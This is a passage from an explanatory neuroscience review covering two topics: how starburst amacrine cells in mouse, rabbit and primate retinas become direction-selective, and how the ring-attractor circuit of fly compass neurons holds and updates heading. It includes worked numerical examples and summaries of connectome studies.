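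In a simplified example, all the BC2 input is at one point on the dendrite and all the BC3a input is 50 micrometres (µm) further out. BC3a responds immediately and BC2 responds after 100 milliseconds, each with a brief pulse of size 1. A spot moving outward at 500 µm per second crosses the BC2 input at time 0 and the BC3a input at 100 milliseconds, so both pulses arrive at 100 milliseconds and add up to 2. When the spot moves inward at the same speed, the BC3a pulse arrives at time 0. The spot reaches the BC2 input at 100 milliseconds and the BC2 pulse arrives at 200 milliseconds, so the dendrite receives two separate pulses of size 1.

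So far the pulses total 2 in both directions, and only the peak differs. The dip in *v*ₜ makes the totals differ too. Suppose the dip is a pulse of −1 that comes 200 milliseconds after the BC3a pulse. During outward motion it arrives at 300 milliseconds, when there is no pulse left to cancel, so the brackets turn it into zero. During inward motion it arrives at 200 milliseconds and cancels the BC2 pulse. The total output is now 2 for outward motion and 1 for inward motion. The model combines both of Barlow and Levick's designs, with the coinciding pulses working like their conjunction detector and the dip like their veto.

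The best speed in this example is the distance divided by the lag, or 50 µm / 0.1 s = 500 µm per second. At other speeds, the BC2 and BC3a pulses miss each other in both directions:

| Speed (µm per second) | Travel time between inputs | Gap between pulses, outward | Gap between pulses, inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| 500 | 100 ms | 0 ms | 200 ms |
| 2,000 | 25 ms | 75 ms | 125 ms |

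Real responses last longer than these pulses, so they can overlap at more speeds. But a circuit with a fixed lag still works best within a limited range of speeds.

### The On pathway

In *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* (2016), Greene, Kim and Seung looked for the same arrangement in On starburst cells. They reconstructed 77 of these cells and the axons of 271 On bipolar cells from the same block of retina. BC7 cells tended to touch the starburst dendrites near the cell body, and BC5 cells touched them at an intermediate distance.

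The BC5 bipolar cells turned out to be three types. The axons of a single bipolar type tile the retina with little overlap. When Greene and colleagues divided the BC5 cells into two groups, many axons within a group overlapped, but when they used three groups, each tiled the retina cleanly. Two of these types, BC5t and BC5i, made most of the BC5 contact with starburst cells.

The evidence for space-time wiring is weaker in the On pathway than in the Off pathway. Shared depth predicted the contact from BC7, BC5t and BC5i well except near the dendrite tips, so these cells need not be especially selective about where they connect. Greene and colleagues also had less evidence about timing. They classed BC7 as sustained and BC5 as transient mainly because types nearer the middle of this part of the retina tend to be more transient, and they acknowledged a conflicting report.

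### Identified synapses

Starburst and ganglion cells often touch without forming synapses, so contact area is an uncertain guide to connections. For *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina* (2016), Ding, Smith and colleagues therefore used a conventionally stained mouse retina, in which they could see the synapses directly. They started from one On–Off direction-selective ganglion cell, followed its inhibitory inputs back to four starburst cells (two On and two Off), and marked the synapses on all four.

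The bipolar inputs were on the inner two-thirds of the dendrites, which agreed with the drop in contact that Kim and colleagues had seen near the tips.

The bipolar types were less neatly arranged. Off starburst cells received most of their input from BC1, BC2 and BC3a. BC1 connected near the cell body and BC3a further out, as space-time wiring requires, but BC2 overlapped with both. This overlap should blur the difference between near and far inputs, whatever BC2's timing is. On starburst cells had BC7 inputs near the cell body and BC5 inputs further out, as Greene and colleagues had inferred. However, one set of recordings had found that BC7 responds transiently, while the model needs its response to be sustained.

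Ding and colleagues suggested that starburst dendrites may simply connect to whichever bipolar cells lie at their depth. Kim and colleagues had studied 79 Off starburst cells and Ding and colleagues only two, but Ding and colleagues counted synapses rather than touches. Differences in classification may also explain part of the disagreement over BC2. Kim and colleagues separated BC1 from BC2 by the thickness of the layer their axons occupy, and their labels for the two types were the reverse of those in an earlier reconstruction.

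### Measuring the timing

The model also depends on the near and far inputs having different time courses, which images of dead tissue cannot show. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022) reviewed the earlier evidence in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites* and found little support for this difference. Electrical recordings and glutamate imaging with small spots of light had both shown that BC5 and BC7 have similar time courses.

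Srivastava and colleagues measured the glutamate that reaches the starburst dendrites. They made On starburst cells produce a protein that brightens when glutamate binds to it, then showed the retina a spot 200 µm wide for two seconds. At each site they divided the average signal in the final second by the peak signal to get an index, which is 0 for a purely transient response and 1 for a fully sustained one. Across 20 dendrites, the index averaged 0.33 near the cell body and 0.16 further out. A larger sample from eight retinas gave 0.34 and 0.21.

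The near signals lasted longer, but latencies and rise times were similar at both distances, so there was no lag like the one in the worked example. A difference in duration can still favour outward motion if the object is large and slow. During outward motion, the near inputs are still releasing glutamate when the object reaches the far inputs and triggers their initial burst. During inward motion, the far inputs have mostly stopped by the time the near inputs start.

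By a rough estimate, outward motion might give a total input only about 15% larger than inward motion. If every input has a peak of 1, outward motion combines the far peak with the near plateau, giving 1 + 0.33 = 1.33, while inward motion combines the near peak with the far plateau, giving 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. The dendrite would have to amplify this difference, for example with calcium channels that open steeply above a certain voltage. The object also has to move slowly enough for a plateau to develop. A bar 400 µm wide covers each point for 0.8 seconds at 500 µm per second, but only 0.2 seconds at 2,000 µm per second.

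Srivastava and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic simulation. They estimated glutamate release from their recordings and placed the inputs according to the synapse positions Ding and colleagues had mapped. The simulated dendrite preferred outward motion most strongly below 500 µm per second. Swapping the near and far time courses made it prefer inward motion, though less strongly, and giving all the inputs the same time course greatly weakened its directional preference. Real starburst dendrites are direction-selective from about 100 to 2,000 µm per second, so the timing of bipolar inputs explains at most the lower part of that range.

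The difference in timing also depends on the stimulus. It was clearer for large spots than for small ones, which may be why earlier imaging missed it, and it disappeared when the stimulus flickered rapidly and at random. The source of the transient signals is uncertain. Srivastava and colleagues confirmed that BC7 releases glutamate in a sustained way, but they could not get the sensor into BC5.

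### Stimulating the whole cell

Kim and colleagues had modelled one dendrite at a time, but a large moving object crosses the whole starburst cell. Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues simulated this case in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* (2023). Their results suggest that weak signals from the rest of the cell can together affect a branch's tip as much as the branch's own inputs. A signal from the opposite side of the cell lost more than 95% of its strength before it reached the recorded dendrite, but each main branch receives less than a tenth of the cell's inputs, so most signals come from elsewhere. Activating the inputs on one branch raised the voltage at its tip by 10.9 millivolts, while activating all the cell's other inputs raised it by 13.2 millivolts.

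Gaynes and colleagues then tested whether space-time wiring still works under these conditions. They searched for the most effective responses for the near and far bipolar cells using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-performing models and randomly changes them. They scored each model by the difference between its calcium responses to outward and inward motion, divided by their sum. The algorithm settled on models with slow, delayed inputs near the cell body and fast, transient inputs further out. These models scored 37%, which means their outward response was about 2.2 times the inward one.

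Inputs modeled on real bipolar cells were less effective. Gaynes and colleagues recorded the glutamate reaching starburst dendrites as bars moved across the retina, and gave the model inputs with those time courses. The best combinations scored 17% for On cells and 21% for Off cells, which means the outward response was about 1.4 and 1.5 times the inward one, respectively. When all the inputs had the same time course, the scores were 5% and 7%. Space-time wiring can therefore increase selectivity substantially, but these scores are upper estimates, because the algorithm could place each kind of input wherever it worked best. Gaynes and colleagues concluded that starburst cells need other mechanisms to reach the selectivity measured in experiments.

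Their recordings also cast doubt on lags measured with flashes. The groups of inputs that responded latest to a flash responded earliest to a moving bar, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two delays. These inputs had wide receptive fields, so a moving bar affected them long before it reached their centre. A flash covers the whole receptive field at once, so it does not reveal this effect. A lag of 50 to 100 milliseconds may therefore shrink, disappear or reverse when the stimulus moves.

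### Inhibition between starburst cells

Starburst cells also inhibit one another, which could produce a preference for outward motion without any difference between bipolar types. Suppose a dendrite points right and receives synapses from the left-pointing dendrites of a starburst cell to its right. Leftward motion is inward for the first dendrite but outward for the neighbour's dendrites, so they release GABA and suppress the first dendrite's response. Rightward motion excites the first dendrite before it reaches the neighbour, whose dendrites respond only weakly.

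This mechanism works best if starburst cells mainly connect through dendrites that point in opposite directions. In the four mouse cells that Ding and colleagues traced, most inhibitory inputs came from other starburst cells, and the connected dendrites tended to point in opposite directions. To test whether the cells formed synapses selectively with opposed dendrites, the team marked every place where the outer third of a neighbour's dendrite passed within 1 µm of a traced cell. The angles between dendrites at these places did not differ significantly from those at the actual synapses (*p* = 0.18).

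This result shows no sign of the selectivity that starburst cells have towards ganglion cells, though it does not prove that the two sets of angles are identical. The opposed wiring between starburst cells could come entirely from their spacing and shape. This wiring would affect the dendrite's signals in the same way whether or not the connections were selective.

More surprisingly, the inhibitory inputs in the mouse were only on the inner third of the dendrites. In earlier reconstructions of rabbit retina, they were along the whole dendrite, and most connections between starburst cells were between outer dendrites.

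Ding and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by modeling one starburst cell surrounded by six others. They spaced the cell bodies 145 µm apart to reproduce the mouse wiring and 200 µm apart to move the inhibitory synapses outward, as in the rabbit. Both versions preferred outward motion at speeds above 500 µm per second. Below that speed, selectivity weakened in the rabbit version but continued down to 100 µm per second in the mouse version. Inhibition has to overlap in time with excitation to suppress the response to inward motion. In the mouse, the inhibitory and excitatory inputs lie closer together, so even a slow object activates them at nearly the same time.

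In the model, the dendrite's preference for outward motion also depended on bipolar cells avoiding its outer third. When Ding and colleagues spread the bipolar inputs evenly along its whole length, the dendrite preferred inward motion. The extra inputs near the tips made neighbouring cells inhibit the dendrite more during outward motion, and let excitation reach it before inhibition during inward motion.

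### Eye size and speed

Ding and colleagues think the difference in wiring compensates for a difference in eye size. A rabbit's eye is about five times as wide as a mouse's, so the same movement in the outside world covers a longer distance on the rabbit's retina. One degree of visual angle spans about 30 µm on the mouse retina and 150 µm on the rabbit retina, so the image of an object moving at 10 degrees per second travels at about 300 µm per second in the mouse and 1,500 µm per second in the rabbit.

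The lower speed limits in the model match when converted to degrees per second in the same way. The mouse limit of 100 µm per second is 100 / 30, or about 3.3 degrees per second, and the rabbit limit of 500 µm per second is 500 / 150, also about 3.3. So the two circuits would detect the same slow movements in the outside world, even though images move across the two retinas at very different speeds.

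To test the prediction for mice, Ding and colleagues filled starburst cells with a calcium-sensitive dye and moved bars across the retina at 30 to 2,000 µm per second. The dendrites remained direction-selective down to at least 100 µm per second. A drug that blocks GABA's main receptors reduced their selectivity, especially at high contrast, where the model predicted that strong excitation would otherwise saturate the dendrite during motion in either direction. The drug also reduced selectivity for expanding and contracting rings that covered only the cell's own dendrites. Earlier studies found no such reduction in rabbits, as expected if inhibition reaches rabbit dendrites further from the cell body.

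These experiments are stronger evidence for the mouse model than for the explanation based on eye size. Ding and colleagues did not repeat the speed test with inhibition blocked, so they did not show that the position of the inhibitory synapses sets the lower limit. Their rabbit map also came from a 1991 reconstruction of only about half the dendrites of one Off starburst cell.

Eye size may affect starburst cells in other animals too. According to *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*, a starburst cell in the tiny eye of a larval zebrafish covers about 15 degrees of visual angle, more than three times as much as in most mammals. Its dendrites appear only weakly direction-selective, although technical limits on the recordings may explain this.

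Mutual inhibition and bipolar input can partly substitute for each other. Hanson and colleagues found that the starburst cells' output stayed almost as selective without mutual inhibition, but lost most of its selectivity when they also blocked bipolar input and excited the cells directly with light. Bipolar input can therefore produce much of the preference without mutual inhibition. It is not clear whether the timing or the position of the input is responsible, because the light excites the whole dendrite, including the tip, and so removes both.

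### Starburst cells in primates

For decades researchers failed to find direction-selective cells in the primate retina. Kim, Peterson and colleagues found them in macaques and made the first recordings from primate starburst cells (*Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, 2022). When they showed the cells expanding and contracting rings, the calcium response near the dendrite tips was about three times as large for outward motion as for inward motion.

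They then reconstructed the central part of one of the recorded starburst cells and found 48 synapses from bipolar cells. Of these, 25 came from midget bipolar cells, which belong to a pathway with sustained responses, and lay an average of 34.5 µm from the cell body. The other 23 came from DB4/5 bipolar cells, which belong to a pathway with transient responses, and lay an average of 54.3 µm away. Space-time wiring predicts this order. But midget synapses occurred all over the traced dendrites, so the separation was only partial, and the map came from a single cell.

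Inhibition seemed to matter less than in the mouse. Blocking the main GABA receptors left the preference for outward motion intact. The preference disappeared when Kim, Peterson and colleagues added a buffer that weakens feedback from horizontal cells to photoreceptors. This feedback gives each bipolar cell an antagonistic surround, a ring around the centre of its receptive field where light has the opposite effect. Without the surround, the response to inward motion grew to match the response to outward motion.

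A bipolar cell can itself be sensitive to direction if its surround acts slightly later than its centre. When a ring appears over the centre and expands, the centre responds before the surround can suppress it, but if the ring contracts from outside, the surround is already active by the time the ring reaches the centre. This effect may apply mainly to expanding and contracting rings, because a bar that crosses the whole receptive field passes through the surround on both sides and so should affect the bipolar cell equally in either direction.

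*Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such bars in a simulation based on the macaque reconstruction. It compared a model that had both bipolar types with one in which sustained midget cells replaced all the transient DB4/5 cells. The second model still preferred outward motion, although it could rely only on the dendrite's shape and the time signals take to travel along it, as in the explanation that Kim, Greene and colleagues had criticised. The dendrite's shape contributed most when small objects moved fast, and the difference between bipolar types contributed most when large objects moved slowly.

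One degree of the visual field spans about 200 µm of retina in the macaque, more than in the mouse, so the same speed across the retina corresponds to slower motion in the visual field. In the simulation by Srivastava and colleagues, bipolar timing had a strong effect only up to about 500 µm per second, which is 17 degrees per second for a mouse but only 2.5 for a macaque. Faster bipolar cells could raise this limit in primates. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether they do, because nobody had precisely measured how these cells respond to moving bars of different widths.

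## How the fly brain holds and updates its heading

*Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (Seelig and Jayaraman, 2015) showed how the compass neurons of a living fly represent its heading. Nobody traced the synapses between these neurons until five years later, and by then experiments on living flies had narrowed down what the wiring should look like.

### A patch of activity that turns with the fly

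Seelig and Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in a steel holder, exposed its brain and set the fly on a 6-millimetre foam ball floating on air. The fly stayed in place but rotated the ball as it walked. An LED screen curved 270 degrees around the fly, and software shifted the image as the ball turned, so the fly controlled its own view. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded calcium in the compass neurons.

These neurons have their dendrites in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the central complex. Each neuron occupies one of 16 wedges, each covering 22.5 degrees of the circle. When the screen showed a bright vertical stripe, a single patch of wedges lit up. This patch, called the activity bump, was about 82 degrees wide at half its peak brightness and moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

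A more complicated pattern of bars still produced one bump of about the same width, so the bump was not a picture of the scene. When there were two identical stripes, the bump followed one of them but occasionally switched to the other. The bump's position for a given heading differed between flies and sometimes between trials, so an observer has to see how the bump lines up with the fly's surroundings before using its position to work out which way the fly is facing.

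The stripe usually influenced the bump more than the fly's own movements did. When Seelig and Jayaraman suddenly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, the bump followed, even though the fly had not turned. When they made the stripe rotate faster or slower than the ball, the bump mostly kept pace with the stripe.

In complete darkness, a single bump still followed the fly's turns, with errors that built up over time. The bump often faded when the fly stood still and reappeared in the same wedges when the fly walked again, sometimes more than 30 seconds later. The calcium signal decays in about 0.4 seconds, so a slow sensor cannot explain why the bump returned to the same place. Over 499 pauses averaging 6.7 seconds, the bump's mean shift was 1 degree, but the standard deviation was about 44 degrees, so the bump could shift substantially during a single pause.

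Seelig and Jayaraman thought the bump looked like the activity of a ring attractor. They also said that each compass neuron might keep itself active through its own ion channels, independently of the network.

### Why a ring of neurons can hold one bump

Theorists proposed ring attractors in the 1990s to explain head-direction cells, neurons in rats that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. They imagined the cells arranged in a circle by preferred heading. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, and cells with very different preferences inhibit one another. The fly's compass neurons physically form a circle, whereas the circle in the rat model is only a way of drawing the network.

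A simple version has *N* neurons with evenly spaced preferred headings:

τ d*h*ᵢ/d*t* = −*h*ᵢ + (1/*N*) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ [*h*ⱼ]₊ + *c*

*W*ᵢⱼ = *J*₀ + *J*₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

*h*ᵢ is the total input to neuron *i*, and θᵢ is its preferred heading. The brackets again set negative values to zero, which turns the input into a firing rate. *c* is a constant input that every neuron receives, and τ sets how quickly activity changes. The term −*h*ᵢ makes activity fade unless input replaces it. *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. *J*₀ is negative and inhibits all neurons equally. *J*₁ is positive and adds excitation between neurons with similar preferred headings and more inhibition between neurons with opposite ones.

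Take six neurons, 60 degrees apart, with *J*₀ = −1, *J*₁ = 4 and *c* = 1. A bump centred on the neuron that prefers 0 degrees then looks like this:

| Preferred heading | Weight from the 0° neuron | Total input | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60° and 300° | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 120° and 240° | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 180° | −5 | −3 | 0 |

The pattern sustains itself. The 0-degree neuron receives 3 × 3 from itself and 1 × 1.5 from each neighbour, which makes 12. Dividing by six and adding the constant input gives 3, the rate it started with. The neuron at 180 degrees receives −5 × 3 from the peak and −3 × 1.5 from each of the peak's neighbours, which makes −24. The same steps give −4 + 1 = −3, so it stays silent.

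The network ends up with only one bump because neither uniform firing nor a pair of opposite peaks lasts. When all six neurons fire at 0.5, the network is also balanced, but this state is unstable. If the neurons on one side fire slightly more and those on the other side slightly less, the connections feed back twice the difference, so the difference grows until the weaker side falls silent. Two small, equal peaks on opposite sides fade because the inhibition each receives from the other cancels the excitation within it, leaving neither with any net excitation from the network.

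The weights depend only on the difference between two headings, so rotating a self-sustaining pattern by 60 degrees gives another self-sustaining pattern. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* that if a network's connections look the same from every position on the circle, one stable bump implies a stable bump at every other position, and the network can move from one to the next without resistance. With six neurons, though, the connections look the same from only six positions. Whether the bump can also rest between them depends on *J*₁.

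### Competing bumps

Many kinds of network can hold a bump, and recordings of normal activity did little to distinguish them. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, therefore gave the fly a false heading. They made the compass neurons produce a light-sensitive channel so that they could activate any part of the ellipsoid body with a strong laser beam. They used the same laser at low power to record the response in tethered flies that were beating their wings.

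As an artificial bump formed, the real one faded. When the laser returned to low power, the artificial bump settled at a normal brightness and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The network now held it as a heading. This is good evidence that the compass neurons are part of the mechanism that holds the heading. If they only copied a heading from elsewhere, forcing activity on them should have had no lasting effect.

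Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested whether the new bump removed the old one by blocking the sensory signals that sustained it, rather than through compass neurons suppressing one another. They activated two places at once, keeping the laser power fixed at one and increasing it at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, even though the laser was still driving the first directly. Blocked sensory signals therefore could not explain the suppression. The slow drift also ruled out a simple winner-take-all network, in which every neuron competes equally with every other, because a bump in such a network should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

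They then compared a ring attractor with cosine-shaped weights, like the six-neuron ring, to one with excitation only between close neighbours and uniform inhibition everywhere else. The two networks respond differently to an outside input that could move the bump. In the six-neuron ring, a neuron 120 degrees from the peak fires only if the outside input exceeds 1.5, and a neuron 180 degrees away fires only if it exceeds 3. With uniform inhibition, the required input should not depend on distance.

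Kim, Rouault and colleagues placed the bump by activating one narrow region, then switched the laser to another region either 90 or 180 degrees away and measured the power needed to make the bump jump. This power did not differ significantly between the two distances (*p* = 0.102), but with about ten flies, that is weak evidence that there was no difference. The size of the input that made the bump jump was stronger evidence. Judging by the brightness of the artificial bumps, it was smaller than the cosine model required and about what the flat-inhibition model predicted. Models between these two extremes fitted only when their excitation was narrow.

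These experiments measured how one group of compass neurons affects another, but did not identify the connections responsible, so the inhibition could pass through other cells. They also provided little evidence about how turning moves the bump, because the bump did not follow turns in the dark when the flies were flying. Kim, Rouault and colleagues suspected that the tether deprived the fly of signals from its halteres, the small balancing organs that sense rotation.

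### How turning moves the bump

Compass neurons send their axons to the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a bicycle's handlebars. The single bump in the ellipsoid body appears twice in the bridge, once in each half. PEN neurons carry signals from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, but shifted by 45 degrees. The shift is clockwise for PEN neurons from the left half of the bridge and counterclockwise for those from the right half.

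In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) realised that this offset could update the heading if turning made the PEN neurons on one side more active than those on the other. They compared the two populations in the noduli, a pair of structures where signals from the left and right PEN neurons are easy to separate. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in activity between the two sides had an average correlation of 0.65 with turning speed.

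Recordings from 12 individual PEN neurons likewise showed that they fired more during turns toward their own side of the brain. Their firing rates differed by an average of 5.6 spikes per second between fast left and right turns. The neurons were also tuned to heading. Their spikes came about 0.12 seconds after the peak of a turn, so they were responding to turns rather than causing them.

Turner-Evans and colleagues next tested the connections in brains removed from the fly. When they activated PEN neurons with light, compass neurons reliably became more active. In the other direction, strong activation of the compass neurons excited the PEN neurons, but weaker activation sometimes excited them, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect. The compass neurons therefore seemed to recruit inhibition as well.

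Suppose that the bump is at 12 o'clock and the fly turns left:

1. Before the turn, compass neurons at 12 o'clock excite PEN neurons in both halves of the bridge. The left PEN neurons excite compass neurons at 1:30, the right ones excite compass neurons at 10:30, and the two effects cancel.
2. As the fly turns left, the left PEN neurons fire more and the right ones fire less.
3. Compass neurons at 1:30 now receive more excitation than those at 10:30. The bump grows on its clockwise side, and inhibition trims the other side.
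4. The centre of the bump has moved clockwise, so the bump excites the next PEN neurons along, which push it further.
5. When the turn ends, the two sides become equally active again and the bump stays at its new position.

The bump moves clockwise while the fly turns counterclockwise, like a compass needle that keeps pointing north as its case rotates.

The bump can move by less than the 45-degree offset because the PEN neurons add to a bump that is already there. As a rough illustration, we can treat the bump as an arrow of length 1 pointing to 12 o'clock. If the left PEN neurons add an arrow of length 0.2 at 45 degrees clockwise, and the right ones add an arrow of length 0.1 at 45 degrees counterclockwise, the sum points about 3 degrees clockwise. If a faster turn changes the lengths to 0.3 and 0, the sum points about 10 degrees clockwise. Repeating this from each new position moves the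 bump smoothly, and faster as the difference between the two sides grows.

Green and colleagues independently published similar findings at the same time. The circuit resembled one that Bruce McNaughton's group had proposed for mammals in 1995 without knowing the anatomy of any such circuit. Jayaraman said in *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Singer, 2017) that the two were almost exactly the same. Nobody had yet seen the fly circuit's synapses, but Jayaraman's laboratory was already tracing them with electron microscopy.

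### Models built from light microscopy

The theory specifies the connections that a compass needs, but not which cells provide them. Before the tracing, modelers chose the cells based on light-microscope anatomy.

Su, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies*, concluded that one loop holds the bump in place and another, containing PEN neurons, shifts it. In the first loop, compass neurons excite PEG neurons, which run from the bridge to the ellipsoid body without an offset and excite the same compass neurons in return. The simulation supported this division. The PEG loop kept the bump steady but did not move it when one side of the bridge received extra input. The PEN loop moved the bump but let it drift more.

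The spiking model of the bridge in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) also relied on direct excitation from PEG neurons to help the bump persist. Both groups showed that a circuit with the assumed connections could work as a compass, but they could not show that the fly had those connections.

### Tracing selected wedges

In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) looked for the connections in the Bock laboratory's images of a female fly's brain. They traced several neurons of each type that the theory seemed to need: compass, PEG, Δ7 and ring neurons, and two kinds of PEN neuron, PEN1 and PEN2. PEN1 neurons carry the turning signal. PEN2 neurons have almost the same shape, but their role was less obvious.

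Only some of the many types of ring neuron respond to visual landmarks. The team recorded from single ring neurons while a stripe moved around the fly, then traced the R4d type, which had responded strongly and consistently. Without the recordings, they could easily have spent months tracing the wrong cells.

The researchers traced neurons in full only within selected wedges of the ellipsoid body and the matching columns of the bridge. Each type of neuron repeats the same shape around the ring, so they expected the connections in one wedge to recur in the others. Tracing only part of the ring saved a great deal of work, but it made the reconstruction unsuited to finding anything that changes gradually around it.

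Turner-Evans and colleagues calculated how many of the synapses on their neurons involved another cell type in the study. These made up about 60% of the inputs in the ellipsoid body and the bridge, about 40% of the inputs in the noduli and about 40% of all outputs. The other synapses connected to neurons they had not traced, so the reconstruction could confirm that a predicted connection was present but could not rule out other important partners.

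The team measured RNA, the working copies of genes, in each cell type to work out which synapses were excitatory. Compass, PEG and PEN neurons had the RNA needed to make and package acetylcholine, which normally excites other neurons in the fly brain. R4d ring neurons had the RNA for making GABA, and Δ7 neurons had the RNA for packaging glutamate.

Because the effect of glutamate depends on the receptor, the team also looked at receptor RNA. The compass neurons contained RNA for an inhibitory glutamate receptor, but not significantly more than the brain as a whole (adjusted *p* = 0.386). Stronger evidence came from an earlier experiment in which activating Δ7 neurons inhibited compass neurons.

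### Predicted and missing connections

Most of the connections the theory required were present. Compass neurons synapsed directly onto PEN1 neurons in the bridge, and PEN1 neurons connected most strongly to compass neurons in the offset wedges. Some columns have one PEN1 neuron and others have two, yet the total number of synapses onto the compass neurons was roughly the same in each sector. Compass neurons in the same wedge also synapsed onto one another, which provides some of the local excitation.

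Δ7 neurons had the right shape to provide inhibition between distant headings. Each received synapses from compass neurons across much of the bridge but sent output to only two or three columns, where it received few of those synapses.

Ring neurons contacted compass neurons much more than they contacted PEN1 neurons, as expected if landmarks act on the heading itself. Models also predicted that a ring neuron would inhibit some headings more than others, so that a landmark could pull the bump to a particular place. But synapse numbers were about equal in all the wedges the team had traced. The predicted difference might lie in wedges they did not trace or in the strength of the synapses, which experience can change.

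The wiring differed most from the earlier models in the connections of the PEG neurons. These neurons received strong input from compass neurons in the bridge but did not synapse back onto them in the ellipsoid body. Instead they contacted PEN2 neurons, which contacted the compass neurons. The loop that Su and colleagues had proposed for holding the bump therefore needed PEN2 neurons as an intermediate step. Modelers had inferred a direct connection from PEG neurons to compass neurons because their branches overlapped.

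In the insect heading circuit, PEN neurons both excite the neurons for nearby headings and carry the turning signal. Theoretical models usually use a separate set of neurons for each function, as *The head direction circuit of two insect species* points out.

### Silencing one cell type at a time

Turner-Evans and colleagues also switched off several of the cell types they had traced to test what each contributes. In most of these experiments, the chosen neurons had a protein that blocks transmitter release at about 30 °C but not at room temperature, so the researchers could record the same fly's bump with and without those neurons' output.

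Blocking the output of the compass neurons destroyed the bump. Activity rose throughout the ellipsoid body when the fly turned and fell soon afterwards, as if the turning signal were still arriving but no longer carried a heading. The compass neurons need their own output to produce their heading signal, so they cannot simply be receiving it from other cells. Kim, Rouault and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by adding activity instead of removing output.

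The evidence that Δ7 neurons supply the compass's long-range inhibition was mixed. When the team imaged Δ7 and compass neurons together, the Δ7 neurons had their own activity bump, 180 degrees from the compass bump. They were most active where the compass neurons were quiet, as expected if they supplied this inhibition. But blocking them left a single compass bump of normal width, which should have spread or split if they were the main source of the inhibition. The bump was dimmer and moved erratically, so it no longer followed the fly's heading reliably.

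Δ7 neurons therefore help the bump track the fly's turns, but something else can keep it to a single patch. Candidates include R4d ring neurons and another type of ring neuron, which the team had not traced, that releases GABA and inhibits compass neurons. Alternatively, the heat may not have blocked the Δ7 neurons completely.

A second source of inhibition, the ring neurons, might also resolve a conflict between Δ7 activity and the earlier laser experiments. Δ7 activity peaks directly opposite the bump, which suggests that inhibition gets stronger with distance from the bump, as in the cosine model. But Kim, Rouault and colleagues had found that inhibition was about equal at 90 and 180 degrees. Ring neurons spread their output around the whole ellipsoid body, so they could make the total inhibition more even, although nobody has measured how much each source contributes.

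To test the longer excitatory loop, the team silenced PEN2 neurons by making them produce a potassium channel that keeps neurons from firing. In the dark, the bump almost disappeared. With a stripe on the screen, it returned and tracked the fly's heading. This fits the idea that the loop through PEG and PEN2 neurons keeps the bump going when there are no landmarks. But the experiment does not isolate that loop, because PEN2 neurons also receive strong input from Δ7 neurons, and the silencing blocked the effect of that input too. The flies had also spent two days at the higher temperature that switched the channel on, which gave the rest of the circuit time to adapt.

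### Connections that nobody had predicted

Turner-Evans and colleagues chose their cells to test existing models, but they marked every synapse they found between those cells, and this revealed several kinds of connection that none of the models included.

Δ7 neurons formed strong connections with one another, and so did R4d ring neurons. In recordings, individual ring neurons became active from time to time in the dark, but the population's overall activity fell when a stripe appeared. The ring neuron that responds best to the stripe probably inhibits the others, which could help the compass select one landmark in a cluttered scene or keep total inhibition within limits. The role of the Δ7 connections is harder to guess, because the RNA data did not show clearly whether glutamate excites or inhibits these cells.

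Other unexpected synapses ran from compass neurons back to PEN neurons within the ellipsoid body. The same small branches there both send and receive signals, whereas researchers had thought that compass neurons mainly received signals in the ellipsoid body and sent them in the bridge. Two cells can therefore excite each other without a signal travelling to the bridge and back. These local loops might help a heading persist while the fly stands still, but the team could not yet say what they do.

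In the bridge, PEN2 neurons were most active where the compass neurons were quiet, the opposite of the pattern in PEN1 neurons. Δ7 neurons contact both types, so they may use glutamate to excite PEN2 neurons and inhibit PEN1 neurons. That would require different receptors, but the RNA for glutamate receptors did not clearly differ between the two types. In the ellipsoid body, PEN2 activity matched that of the PEG neurons. The two ends of a PEN2 neuron may be electrically separate, with each carrying its own signal. A table of connections that treats each neuron as a single unit would not show this separation.

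The circuit also had more than one source of almost everything the theory required. Local excitation came from contacts between compass neurons, from loops with PEN neurons and from the longer route through PEG neurons. Inhibition came from Δ7 neurons and several types of ring neuron. Turner-Evans and colleagues think this redundancy may protect the compass from noise and uneven synapse strengths. As in the retina, the redundancy also makes silencing experiments harder to interpret.

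### A continuous heading from few neurons

The fly has an estimated 54 compass neurons in 16 wedges. Theorists had assumed that a ring attractor needs very many neurons. In a small one, the bump should be more stable at some positions than at others, so it should slide to the nearest stable position whenever the fly stops.

In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in flies walking in the dark. If there were preferred headings, the bump should gather at a few fixed positions during pauses, fail to follow very slow turns, and move at an uneven speed during faster ones. They found no clear sign of any of these. The bump's drift during pauses was most often close to zero, and the bump did not settle at any particular set of positions.

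The size of the errors alone could not have settled this. If a ring of 16 units has 16 preferred headings, no heading is more than about 11 degrees from one of them. That is much less than the 44-degree spread in Seelig and Jayaraman's pauses, so researchers had to look at where the bump stopped as well as how far it moved. Performance also varied a good deal between flies. Noorman and colleagues base their argument on the best performance they saw, partly because walking on a ball with its head fixed may impair a fly's sense of turning.

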